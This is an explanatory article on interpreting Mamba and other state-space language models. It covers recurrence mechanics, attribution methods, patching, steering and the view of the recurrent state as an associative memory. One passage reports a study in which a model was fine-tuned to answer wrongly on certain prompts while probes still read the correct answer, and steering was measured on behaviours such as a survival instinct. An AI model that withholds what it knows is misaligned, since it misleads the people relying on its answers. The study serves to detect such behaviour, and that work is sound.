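# Mechanistic interpretability of Mamba and other state-space language models

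## How a selective state-space model carries information forward

Mamba is a neural-network architecture for processing sequences, especially text. Gu and Dao (2023) proposed it in *Mamba* as an alternative to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Like a transformer, a Mamba language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Mamba is a state-space model. The equations for such models come from control theory, where they describe a system whose internal state changes in response to input. Mamba and its close relatives RWKV, xLSTM and Gated DeltaNet are all recurrent, meaning that a layer keeps a summary of the text so far and updates it at every token.

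Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithms a trained network runs by tracing how its internal quantities produce its output. Researchers built most of its tools for transformers. How well those tools work on Mamba depends first on where a Mamba layer stores information about earlier tokens and on the paths through which one token can affect another.

### A cache that grows and a state that does not

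In a transformer, attention carries information from token to token. An attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. At a later token, it computes a query, compares it with all the keys, and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better. To generate text, a transformer therefore has to store the keys and values of every past token, and this store, the KV cache, grows with the text. A recurrent layer instead has a recurrent state, an array of fixed size that it updates at each token and reads from. Gu and Dao describe the difference in terms of compression. Attention is effective but inefficient because it does not compress its context at all. A recurrent model is efficient, but its performance is limited by how well its state compresses the context.

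Mamba-2.8b, the largest of the original models, has 5,120 channels in each layer and a state of 16 numbers per channel, according to Danielle and Paulo's *ophiology or how the mamba architecture works*. Each layer therefore stores 81,920 numbers, however many tokens the model has read. A transformer layer of the same width, with ordinary multi-head attention, stores 5,120 numbers for each token (a key and a value of 2,560 each), so its cache matches the size of the Mamba state after 16 tokens. Mamba uses two layers for each pair of attention and feed-forward blocks in a transformer, so across whole models the transformer stores more after about 32 tokens, or a sentence or two.

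For interpretability, how a model arranges stored information matters at least as much as how much it stores. A transformer's KV cache has a separate entry for each token, so a researcher can delete or swap one token's entry without changing the others, though lower layers may already have mixed in information from other tokens. A recurrent layer adds the contributions of all tokens into the same numbers.

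### One token through one layer

At each token position, a Mamba model maintains a vector called the residual stream, which is 2,560 numbers long in Mamba-2.8b. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The final vector is therefore the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model initially looks up for the token) and the outputs of all the layers. Researchers can remove a single term from this sum or trace it into the input of a later layer. Much of the literature uses "hidden state" for both the residual stream and the recurrent state. The residual stream passes from layer to layer at one token position, while the recurrent state passes from token to token within one layer.

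Inside the layer, two linear projections expand the normalized stream into two vectors of 5,120 numbers each. The first vector passes through the short convolution and then the recurrence, while the second becomes a gate. The convolution replaces each channel's value with a weighted sum of that value and the channel's values at the three preceding tokens. Each channel has its own learned weights. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found that the weight on the farthest token was always zero in mamba-370m, a smaller model with 48 layers, probably because of a bug in the training code. That model's filter therefore reaches back only two tokens.

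Next comes a nonlinearity, SiLU, which multiplies each number by its own sigmoid; large positive values pass almost unchanged and large negative ones shrink to nearly nothing. The result, x, enters the recurrence, which updates the state and returns one number y per channel. The layer multiplies y by the gate, projects the product back down to 2,560 numbers, and adds it to the residual stream. In symbols, with ⊗ for multiplication entry by entry:

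x = SiLU(conv(W_a r))

g = SiLU(W_g r)

y = SSM(x)

o = W_o (y ⊗ g)

The gate g affects only the layer's output at the current token. A gate value near zero suppresses a channel's output at that token but doesn't change the channel's state, so the layer can still output the same content at a later token.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso point out that only two of these steps, the convolution and the recurrence, let one token affect another. The other steps process each position separately. The convolution feeds into the recurrence, so an experimenter who alters the convolution's input also alters the recurrence's input.

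The original Mamba also has no separate multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which interpretability work on transformers has relied on heavily. A transformer alternates attention with MLPs, feed-forward blocks that transform each position separately, and earlier studies traced much of transformers' factual recall to the MLPs. Gu and Dao merged the two kinds of block into one and repeated it throughout the network.

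### The recurrence and its step size

For one channel with a single state entry, the recurrence is

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t x_t

y_t = c_t h_t

Here h_t is the state after token t. The retention factor a_t sets how much of the old state is kept, b_t sets how strongly the new input enters, and c_t sets how strongly the output draws on the state. With 16 state entries per channel, the output is the sum of 16 products c_t h_t, one for each entry. The layer also adds D x_t to the output, so the current input can reach the output without passing through the state.

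Mamba computes these coefficients afresh at each token:

Δ_t = softplus(w · x_t + bias)

a_t = exp(Δ_t A)

b_t = Δ_t B_t

In the first line, x_t is the whole vector of channels. The function softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is always positive, so the step size Δ_t is too. A is a learned number for each entry of each channel's state, and the model stores it in a form that forces it to be negative. The retention factor therefore lies between 0 and 1, which keeps the state from growing exponentially along the text, as Danielle and Paulo explain. B_t and C_t (the source of c_t) are linear functions of x_t with 16 numbers each. All channels in the layer share B_t and C_t, but the step size differs from channel to channel.

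Each channel runs its own recurrence, but its step size depends on all 5,120 channels of the input, so the channels are less independent than the recurrence alone suggests. Δ_t, B_t and C_t do not depend on the layer's own recurrent state. The layer's input at a given token therefore determines what the layer keeps and writes there, though the convolution and the lower layers may already have added context to that input.

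The word "selective" refers to this dependence on the input. S4, an earlier state-space model, used the same Δ, A, B and C at every token. Gu and Dao compared fixed and selective recurrences on selective copying, a synthetic task in which the model must reproduce certain tokens that lie at random distances among filler. Inside the same Mamba block, the fixed recurrence reached 56.4% accuracy and the selective one 99.8%. Without any gate around the recurrence, the figures were 18.3% and 97.0%, so gating helped the fixed version but left it far less accurate than the selective one. Gu and Dao name Δ as the main source of the improvement, but these figures do not isolate its effect, because the selective version makes Δ, B and C all depend on the input.

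Δ controls both how much of the old state the model keeps and how much of the new input it writes. This follows from the continuous-time system that the equations start from, h′(t) = A h(t) + B x(t), in which the state decays at a rate set by A while the input flows in. Δ is the length of time the system is exposed to a token. The longer the exposure, the more the old content decays and the more the new input accumulates.

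The exact conversion from continuous time to tokens is a point on which the original paper and its code disagree. Gu and Dao state a rule, the zero-order hold, that treats the input as constant over the interval. With A = −1 and B = 1 it gives a writing strength of 1 − exp(−Δ). Keeping and writing then add up to exactly 1, and Gu and Dao prove that the recurrence in this case reduces to the gate of a classical recurrent network:

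h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where g_t (unrelated to the layer's output gate) is the sigmoid of the same linear function that softplus turns into Δ_t. But Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, report that the released code of both Mamba and Mamba-2 keeps exp(ΔA) and writes ΔB, a simpler approximation for which they supply the missing derivation. For small steps the two rules hardly differ. For large ones they do, as the figures for A = −1 and B = 1 show:

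| Δ | Kept after 1 token | Kept after 100 tokens | Writing strength, stated rule | Writing strength, released code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 37% | 0.00995 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.005% | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 14% | practically nothing | 0.86 | 2 |

Reverse-engineering a trained model requires the last column. Describing the update as a gate that divides a fixed total weight between the old state and the new input is a good guide to the model's behaviour, but it understates how strongly a token with a large step size writes to the state.

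Suppose this channel's state is empty when a name arrives with x = 0.5 and Δ = 2, so the layer writes 2 × 0.5 = 1. A hundred filler words follow, each with Δ = 0.01, and the name's contribution to the state shrinks to 0.37. If every filler word also has x = 0.5, each writes only 0.005, but together they leave about 0.32 in the state, nearly as much as remains of the name. A small step size therefore protects the state well against any single token but much less well against a long run of them. Keeping filler out altogether also requires B_t x_t to be close to zero. If a second name then arrives with the same x and Δ as the first, the layer shrinks the existing state to 14% of its value, which leaves 0.05 from the first name, and adds 1 for the second.

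Gu and Dao write that, at the extremes, a large Δ resets the state and focuses on the current input, while a small Δ preserves the state and ignores the input. They suggest that a model could reset its state where one document ends and an unrelated one begins. The equations allow this, but only measurement can show whether a trained model does it.

A real channel has several such entries, which decay at different rates. Under the default initialization that Gu and Dao describe, the 16 values of A in a channel run from −1 to −16 in steps of one. At Δ = 0.01, the slowest entry keeps 99% of its value per token and the fastest keeps 85%, so after 100 tokens the fastest has lost practically everything. The initial step sizes range from 0.001 to 0.1, so before training the slowest entry's half-life can be anywhere from about 7 to about 700 tokens.

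### Mamba-2 and the wider family

Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced Mamba-2, which has a slightly less flexible recurrence so that graphics processors can train it faster. It groups channels into heads of 64 or 128 and uses one retention factor for the whole head, whereas Mamba had a separate factor for every entry of the state. This saves computation and so makes a larger state practical. Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026), in *GHOST*, report that the state grew from 16 to 128 entries per channel, which increases the recurrent state of a 1.3-billion-parameter model from about 12 MB to about 100 MB. Mamba-2 also computes x, B, C and Δ in parallel at the start of the layer, and adds a normalization before the output projection, which *Transformers to SSMs* (2024) says remedies instability when training larger models.

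Two of these changes matter for interpretation. First, all the state entries in a Mamba-2 head decay at the same rate, so a channel no longer contains both fast and slow entries. Second, in Menezes and Kyrillidis's equations, the convolution acts on x, B and C but not Δ, so the step size depends only on the residual stream at the current token. In the original Mamba, the step size depends on the convolution's output, and therefore also on the preceding few tokens.

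The state of a Mamba-2 head is a matrix, as it is in several related architectures. Linear attention, a variant of attention without the softmax that normalizes the weights, can run as a recurrence. At each token it adds the outer product of a value vector and a key vector (every entry of one times every entry of the other) to a matrix, and it reads the matrix by multiplying it with a query. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) compares architectures by what they do to that matrix before they write to it. Plain linear attention leaves it unchanged, RetNet shrinks it by a fixed factor, and Mamba-2 shrinks it by a factor that depends on the input. Yang and colleagues find the same form of recurrence in xLSTM. Their own Gated DeltaNet adds the delta rule, which writes only the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key. RWKV originally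 used a different design, which Gu and Dao describe as the ratio of two state-space models with fixed dynamics, but later versions also use a matrix.

| Architecture | Recurrent state | Old state at each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | One matrix per head | Stays as it is |
| RetNet | One matrix per head | Shrinks by a fixed factor |
| RWKV, first version | Two running sums per channel | Shrinks by a fixed factor per channel |
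| Mamba | 16 numbers per channel | Each entry shrinks by its own input-dependent factor |
| Mamba-2, xLSTM (matrix form) | One matrix per head | Shrinks by one input-dependent factor |
| Gated DeltaNet | One matrix per head | Shrinks likewise, and loses part of what it held under the current key |

Large models now use these layers too. Lahoti and colleagues cite hybrids from NVIDIA, Tencent, the Kimi team and others that combine attention with recurrent layers such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Their own Mamba-3 alternates recurrent blocks with MLPs, much as transformers alternate attention with MLPs, and adds a rotation to the state update. At each step, it also writes a blend of the current and previous tokens' inputs to the state. Together with learned offsets on B and C, this blend lets the model do without the short convolution.

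According to the blog post *Mamba-3 Part 1*, an early version of that convolution appeared in H3, a predecessor of Mamba, and was influenced by interpretability work at Anthropic on how transformers copy patterns from their context. RWKV-4 had a similar mechanism called the token shift.

### Patching, ablation and probes

Most of the evidence about what these layers do in trained models comes from three methods. An example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) can illustrate all three. The model should complete the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball", and the same prompt with Pelé as the subject with "soccer".

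Activation patching takes three runs. In the clean run the model reads the Jordan prompt, and the researcher stores its internal values. In the corrupted run it reads the Pelé prompt. The patched run repeats the Pelé prompt with one internal value replaced by its counterpart from the clean run, say the residual stream at the last token of the name after layer 20, and everything downstream recomputes from there. Sharma and colleagues measure the result as an indirect effect, where p is the probability of "basketball" in each run:

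IE = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose the probability is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.65 in the patched run. The indirect effect is then (0.65 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.8, so patching this one vector restores 80% of the difference in probability between the clean and corrupted runs.

Such a result is causal, because changing the value changed the answer. But it does not show that the model computed the fact at that place, since the vector may pass along what earlier layers computed. Sharma and colleagues note that patching the last token in the final layers is bound to score high, because the patch carries over most of the clean run's computation. Patching also cannot detect information that the two prompts share, such as the fact that both men are athletes. When Sharma and colleagues patched the outputs of individual components, they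 restored a window of ten layers at a time, so their results identify a region of the network more than a specific layer. They also observe, from earlier work on transformers, that a good place to patch is not necessarily the best place to edit the model's weights.

A layer's recurrent state has no separate slot for the name "Jordan", so replacing the state just after the name replaces everything the layer has retained from the prompt so far. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues found that methods that cut individual attention links do not transfer to Mamba as easily as patching does.

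Ablation tests what happens when a component's contribution is removed. A researcher might set the output of layer 20 to zero on the Jordan prompt and measure the probability of "basketball". If the probability collapses, the model depended on that output in some way. But later layers may never receive a zero output in normal operation, in which case the collapse may reflect the unusual input more than the loss of information. Replacing the output with an average over many prompts can cause the same problem, as Ensign and Garriga-Alonso explain. Resample ablation largely avoids it by inserting the value from the Pelé run. This is patching in the opposite direction, and it removes only what distinguishes Jordan from Pelé, leaving the processing common to both prompts intact. When an ablation has little effect, the component may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may have compensated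 for its absence.

Probing does not change the model's computation. The researcher collects the residual stream at the last token of many athletes' names and trains a simple classifier to predict the sport from it. If the classifier does well on athletes it has not seen, the residual stream contains the sport in a form that a simple function can read, but the model may never use that information. A failed probe is even weaker evidence, since the sport may be present in a form too complicated for the classifier.

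The same caution applies to other observational measures. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso estimated how long each token's contribution to a layer's recurrent state lasted by comparing it with the state at later tokens. They warned against relying heavily on the resulting pattern because it was not causal evidence. The pattern suggested that the layer stored names one token after they appeared, and they tested this by resample ablation of the convolution.

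## Reading a recurrence as attention

Unlike attention, a Mamba layer never compares two tokens directly. But its state update only multiplies and adds, so one can calculate exactly how much each earlier input contributes to a later output of the recurrence. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) arranged these contributions in a table that resembles a transformer's attention pattern. Several later methods for interpreting Mamba build on that table or correct it.

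### The implicit attention matrix

Take a channel with one state entry, and start with the state empty. After the first token the state is b_1 x_1. At the second token the layer multiplies this by a_2 and adds b_2 x_2, and at the third it multiplies the total by a_3 and adds b_3 x_3. The output at the third token is therefore

y_3 = c_3 a_3 a_2 b_1 x_1 + c_3 a_3 b_2 x_2 + c_3 b_3 x_3

Each input has its own coefficient. In general, the weight of token j in the output at token i is

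α_ij = c_i (a_(j+1) ⋯ a_i) b_j

For a single state entry, the weight of token j in the output at token i is the product of the readout at i, the retention factors of every token after j up to and including i, and the writing strength at j. With 16 state entries per channel, each weight is the sum of 16 such products. A token's weight in its own output involves no retention factor, and tokens after i have weight zero. The table of all these weights is the implicit attention matrix.

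Suppose the writing strengths at three tokens are 1, 0.2 and 0.5, the retention factors at the second and third are 0.9 and 0.5, and the readouts are 1, 1 and −2:

| Output at | Weight of token 1 | Weight of token 2 | Weight of token 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Token 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Token 3 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1 | −2.1 |

If the inputs are 2, 1 and 1, the last row gives −1.8 − 0.2 − 1 = −3. The recurrence gives the same answer. Its state is 2, then 2, then 1.5, so the last output is −2 × 1.5 = −3.

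In a transformer, the softmax makes every weight positive and every row sum to one, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. Mamba's weights can be negative, in which case the channel subtracts the token's input, and a row can have any total. The first version of RWKV is an exception in this family because it divides its weights by their sum, as softmax does (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024, *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*).

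Another difference is that each new token's retention factor scales the weights of all earlier tokens. The factor of 0.5 at token 3 halves the weights of both tokens 1 and 2. In this example, token 1 outweighs token 2 by 4.5 to 1 in both rows because the state has a single entry, and the readout can only rescale that entry or flip its sign. Favouring token 1 at one position and token 2 at the next requires several state entries, with different tokens writing to them in different proportions.

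Ali and colleagues use the dependence on intervening tokens to show that one Mamba channel can count the current run of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, while one attention head cannot. The channel adds 1 to its state at each 1 and resets the state at each 0. Their proof assumes a one-dimensional attention head and leaves out Mamba's step size, so it has little bearing on full-size layers.

There are also far more matrices. Mamba has one per channel, or 5,120 in each layer of Mamba-2.8b. The channels share B and C, so their matrices differ only because of the step size and A, but there are still too many to inspect by eye. Mamba-2 has one matrix per head, so a layer of the same width with 64-channel heads has 80.

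### Using the matrix to explain predictions

Ali and colleagues extracted the matrices from Mamba-130m and compared them with the attention of Pythia-160m, a transformer trained on the same text. The patterns looked alike, and in both models links between distant tokens appeared in the deeper layers. But the plots show absolute values, so readers can't tell which weights are negative, and the rescaling makes some nearly inactive columns look active.

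"The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models" adapts two transformer interpretability methods to Mamba. Attention rollout averages each layer's attention matrices over its channels, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the results across layers to get one map from inputs to output. Positive and negative weights can cancel in that average. Mamba-Attribution multiplies the averaged matrix by gradients for a chosen answer and keeps only the positive values.

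Most of the tests used image classifiers. Ali and colleagues blacked out the patches ranked highest in a map and averaged the model's accuracy as they erased 10% to 90% of the image. A lower average indicates a better map. With the raw weights as the map, the average was 17.3% for the Mamba model and 20.7% for a transformer. Erasing the lowest-ranked patches first should do little harm, so a higher average is better on that test, but Mamba again scored lower, at 34.0% against 40.8%. They suggest that Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, and they warn against using such scores to rank architectures by explainability. On film reviews, Mamba-Attribution did about as well as its counterpart on BERT, an older transformer.

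### What the weights leave out

The weight α_ij multiplies x_j, which the convolution and SiLU compute from up to four tokens, not from token j alone. The gate and output projection then change the recurrence's output. In the three-token example, a gate value of 0.01 at the last token would shrink the output from −3 to −0.03 without changing any number in the table.

The matrix also describes only one pass through the model. Replacing token j with another word changes x_j, b_j and a_j, which changes the weights of token j and all earlier tokens. Multiplying α_ij by the change in x_j therefore does not predict the effect of the replacement.

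Wolf and colleagues, the same three researchers, soon addressed the first of these problems. They wrote the convolution as a matrix M that spreads each token over the next few positions. Once the model has run, the sigmoids inside SiLU are known numbers that fit into a diagonal matrix S. The gate values fit into another, G. For each channel the whole chain is then

H = G α S M

They report that maps built from H explain predictions better than maps built from α alone, in both vision and language. They also derive similar matrices for Mamba-2, RWKV and Griffin, another recurrent architecture. The formula reproduces the channel's output exactly for a given text, but it does not fix the second problem, because G, S and α still depend on that text.

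### LaTIM

*LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) presents a method, LaTIM, that computes one contribution per pair of tokens for a whole layer, without averaging thousands of matrices. Each contribution is a vector, the part of the layer's output at token i that comes from token j. The convolution feeds token j into the recurrence at its own position and at the next three, so LaTIM adds up all four routes. It then applies the actual gate values and the output projection, and in Mamba-2 it treats the normalization as a fixed scaling. Finally, it reduces the vector to a score, such as its length.

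The SiLU step prevents an exact split because SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. If two tokens contribute 2 and −2 to a channel, they cancel and SiLU returns 0, but applying SiLU to each separately gives 1.76 and −0.24, which add up to 1.52. Pitorro and Treviso still found that applying it separately gave smaller errors than the other approximations they tried. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, the average error per layer rose from 0.21 in the first third of the network to 0.57 in the last. They also retrained the model without this step, which makes the split exact, and translation quality hardly changed (83.3 against 83.4 on COMET, an automatic score).

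Pitorro and Treviso first tested LaTIM on small models trained to repeat a string of 50 tokens, where each copied token should draw on its original. They scored each map by average precision, which measures how well it ranks these expected pairs above the rest. On Mamba-2, LaTIM scored 0.86 and the implicit attention matrix scored 0.49. On the original Mamba, the best LaTIM variant scored 0.47 and the matrix scored 0.36. They call this a test of faithfulness, but an accurate map would score badly if the model copied without relying on the expected pairs.

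LaTIM was more useful in explaining an error. Pitorro and Treviso gave Mamba-2 a text containing two keys, each with its own number, and asked for one key's number. The model returned the other key's number. LaTIM's map concentrated on the two numbers, while the implicit attention matrix also highlighted irrelevant words such as "mentioned". At this size the model answered correctly 100% of the time with one key in the text and 57.6% with two, not much better than picking one of the two numbers at random.

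### MambaLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's score for an answer and works backwards, dividing that score among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the tokens. The total should stay the same at every step. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) began with the simplest version, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the score, and found that the total changed at three places in Mamba: the SiLU activation, the selective recurrence and the gate.

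The gate, the simplest case, multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If both equal x, the output is x², which is 9 when x is 3. The gradient is then 6, so multiplying gradient by input gives 18, twice the score to be distributed. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues restore the correct total by treating one of the two factors as a constant. For SiLU, they hold the sigmoid constant, as in the matrix S above. For the recurrence, they hold a, b and c constant, so relevance flows back along the weights of the implicit attention matrix.

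| Part of the layer | Ali and colleagues, raw matrix | Wolf and colleagues | Pitorro and Treviso | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Left out | Written as a matrix | Four routes per token, added up | Own propagation rule |
| SiLU | Left out | Sigmoid held constant | Applied to each piece separately | Sigmoid held constant |
| Recurrence | a, b, c held constant | Same | Same | Same |
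| Gate | Left out | Held constant | Held constant | Half the product held constant |

To evaluate MambaLRP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed words from a text in order of relevance and tracked the model's score for its original answer. With a good explanation, the score falls quickly when the most relevant words are removed first and slowly when they are removed last, so they used the area between the two curves to compare methods. On film-review sentiment with Mamba-130m, MambaLRP reached 1.98, Mamba-Attribution 1.19 and attention rollout 0.66, while a random order was near zero. MambaLRP also led on the other three text datasets and at all three model sizes. Removing its rule for the recurrence lowered its result to 0.58, while removing the gate rule lowered it to 1.72 and removing the SiLU rule to 1.94, so the treatment of the recurrence matters most here. Unlike the copying test,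 this test measures the model's behaviour directly, but a text with words removed is an unusual input.

MambaLRP's average precision on the copying test was only 0.22. The translation results were more mixed. On German–English sentences with hand-made word alignments, Pitorro and Treviso measured an alignment error of 0.44 for LaTIM and 0.85 for the implicit attention matrix in the larger of their two original-Mamba models, each at its best layer. MambaLRP, which gives one map for the whole network, had an error of 0.47, compared with 0.69 for the LaTIM variant that also covers the whole network. LaTIM is therefore better for identifying which tokens a particular layer combines, and MambaLRP for identifying which words a final answer depends on. Neither method intervenes in the model. A causal test would block the flow of information from one token to another and check whether the answer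 changes, as studies of factual recall have done.

### Lenses, steering and probes

Attribution methods had to be rebuilt this much because they depend on how a layer mixes tokens. The residual stream plays the same role in Mamba as in a transformer, so methods that only read or change the stream should transfer more easily. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three such methods on Mamba and RWKV in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*

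The first was the tuned lens. Its simpler predecessor, the logit lens, decodes the residual stream after a middle layer as if it were the final one, which shows the next token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The tuned lens first applies a linear map and an offset, trained for that layer to match the model's final prediction. On Mamba and RWKV, as on transformers, its predictions were better than the logit lens's and improved steadily with depth. One difference was that both lenses return the input token in Mamba's earliest layers, because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to decode predictions, a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

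To steer the models, Paulo and colleagues used pairs of multiple-choice prompts, one ending in the answer that shows a behaviour and the other in the opposite answer. They averaged the difference between the two residual streams at the answer letter to get a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model runs should make the behaviour more or less likely. They compared Mamba-2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on the same data. The largest change in probability was 0.15 for Mamba, on expressions of a survival instinct, and 0.2 for BTLM, on hallucination. Steering barely changed sycophancy or refusal. These figures are for the layer where steering worked best for each behaviour.

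A recurrent model can be steered through its recurrent state as well as its residual stream. Paulo and colleagues expected the compressed state to make steering easier, and they computed the same average difference for it. Adding this difference to the state changed behaviour. Steering both state and stream usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller one than the two separate effects added together. Paulo and colleagues suggest this is probably because changing the residual stream already changes what the layers write to their states. State steering is more convenient because a single change just before the reply can carry forward, whereas residual steering adds its vector at every token the model generates. After one such change, derived from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English", RWKV-v5 replied in French to an English request for a story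 about dogs. The paper gives only a handful of such stories and no count of failures. How long the effect lasts must depend on the retention factors of the altered state entries.

The third experiment tested whether probes could detect knowledge that a model does not express. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The best probe averaged 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, although on two of the arithmetic tasks the probes did no better than chance in either model. Probes could often read the correct answer from the residual stream even when the model gave the wrong one. A detector meant to flag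 Bob prompts as unusual worked slightly less well on Mamba (0.76 to 0.82) than on BTLM (0.81 to 0.85).

Paulo and colleagues concluded that these tools largely worked without modification. Later work supports that for the residual stream but finds that the stream leaves out a good deal. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built a lens for the recurrent state. It translates the state into words using the average effect that a small change in the state has on the final residual stream. They checked how highly the lens ranked an intermediate concept the model should need, such as the country in a question about that country's language. On Mamba-2, the state lens beat the logit lens, the tuned lens and their own residual-stream lens on all six kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.795 on arithmetic with several operations, against 0.460 for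 the residual-stream lens, but only 0.101 on poetry.

Results on steering are less settled. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an average benchmark gain of 8.27% across seven state-space models from steering selected activations. When it compared steering sites on an instruction-following benchmark, however, the chosen site only preserved the original accuracy, and the others lowered it. Wang and Reid confirm that changing the recurrent state alone can make a model name a chosen concept, but getting the model to reason with that concept is harder. If an edit replaces Brazil with Mexico in a question about the country's language, the model should answer "Spanish", but with their most effective steering method the models often output the edited concept itself. In Mamba-3, also editing the residual stream sometimes undid a redirection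 that the state edit alone had achieved.

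## The recurrent state as an associative memory

All entries of a Mamba-2 head's state decay at the same rate, so the weight of an earlier token in a later output is the dot product of the earlier token's B vector and the later token's C vector, scaled by decay and step size. B therefore acts like a key, C like a query and the input x like a value. This makes the state an associative memory, a store that returns a value when a query matches its key.

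### Storing pairs by addition

Leave decay aside and start from an empty matrix S. To store a value v under a key k, the layer adds their outer product:

S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

To read the memory, the layer multiplies S by a query q. Since (v kᵀ) q equals v (k · q), the result is the sum of all stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. If the query is one of the stored keys, k_i, and all keys have length 1, then

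S k_i = v_i + Σ v_j (k_j · k_i), summing over all j other than i

The first term is the value the layer should return. The rest is interference from the other pairs, which is guaranteed to be zero only if every other key is orthogonal to k_i, meaning that their dot product is zero. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so a Mamba-2 head with 128-dimensional keys can hold at most 128 pairs without interference.

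A small example uses keys of two numbers and values of one, so the state is just two numbers. Storing 2 under (1, 0) gives the state (2, 0). Storing 5 under (0.6, 0.8) adds (3, 4), which makes it (5, 4). Reading with the first key now returns 5 instead of 2, and reading with the second returns 6.2 instead of 5. The two keys have a dot product of 0.6, so each read picks up 0.6 times the other value. (That the first read happens to equal the second value is a coincidence.)

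### Fast weights and linear attention

This kind of memory is older than the transformer. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) traces it to networks that Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s. In those systems, a network with ordinary "slow" weights computed changes to the "fast" weights of a second network as the input came in. It could do this by adding the outer product of two vectors it had produced to the fast weights. Earlier outer-product memories associated patterns that someone had supplied, whereas the slow network learned which patterns to associate.

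Attention without softmax is such a system. If the columns of K and V are the past keys and values, it computes V (Kᵀ q), which scores the query against every key and sums the values weighted by those scores. The same product can be grouped as (V Kᵀ) q, where V Kᵀ is the sum of outer products above. A model can therefore store this one matrix instead of every key-value pair and get the same output. Softmax prevents this regrouping because it must be applied to the scores before they are multiplied by the values. Linear attention replaces softmax by passing keys and queries through a feature map φ and using φ(k) · φ(q) as the score. The dimension of φ(k) then limits how many pairs the matrix can store without interference.

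Schlag and colleagues tested that limit by giving small models between 20 and 600 key-value pairs, with no repeated keys, and then asking for the value of one key. With keys of 64 numbers, plain linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs. Feature maps that expanded the keys to 128, 256 and 384 numbers raised the limit to about the same numbers of pairs. Softmax attention did best, although it also failed to converge fully above 500 pairs. The models evidently learned keys that were close to orthogonal, at least on a task that required nothing else.

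### The delta rule

Addition never removes anything. If a text gives a new value for an old key, both values stay in the matrix and a read returns their sum. Schlag and colleagues replaced addition with an update that first reads what the state already returns for the new key, v̄ = S k. It then mixes this with the new value, using a writing strength β between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from its input:

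v_new = β v + (1 − β) v̄

The layer takes v̄ kᵀ out of the state and puts v_new kᵀ in. Most of the v̄ terms cancel, which leaves the delta rule:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β (v − v̄) kᵀ

Widrow and Hoff published the rule in 1960 as a way to correct errors in learning. It is one step of gradient descent on the squared error ½‖S k − v‖², with β as the learning rate. The state can therefore be read as the weight matrix of a small linear model that takes one training step per token.

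In the example with β = 1, the first write again gives the state (2, 0). Reading that state with the second key gives 1.2, so the layer writes only the missing 3.8, which adds (2.28, 3.04) and brings the state to (4.28, 3.04). Reading with the second key now gives exactly 5, and reading with the first gives 4.28. With β = 0.5, the second write would have moved the second key's reading only halfway from 1.2 to 5, to 3.1. The overwrite at β = 1 is exact only because the key has length 1, so Gated DeltaNet normalizes its keys to that length. A β above 1 would reverse the sign of what the state previously returned for that key, which matters for state tracking.

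For the first key, the delta rule's 4.28 contains the same 3 units of interference as the 5 that addition gives. It is closer to the correct 2 only because the second write removed part of the first pair's own contribution, which fell from 2 to 1.28. If the second value were −5, addition would return −1 for the first key and the delta rule −1.72, which is further from 2. The delta rule prevents older pairs from interfering with the newest one, but the newest still interferes with older pairs unless their keys are orthogonal to its key.

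The state has enough space for both pairs, since (2, 4.75) would return 2 and 5 exactly. A single pass of the delta rule misses this state because each step corrects only the current pair. Each further pass through the two pairs would cut the remaining error to 36% of its previous value. Yang and colleagues, who proposed Gated DeltaNet, mention a design called the Mesa layer that fits all the pairs so far at once. A rule of that kind would find the exact state here.

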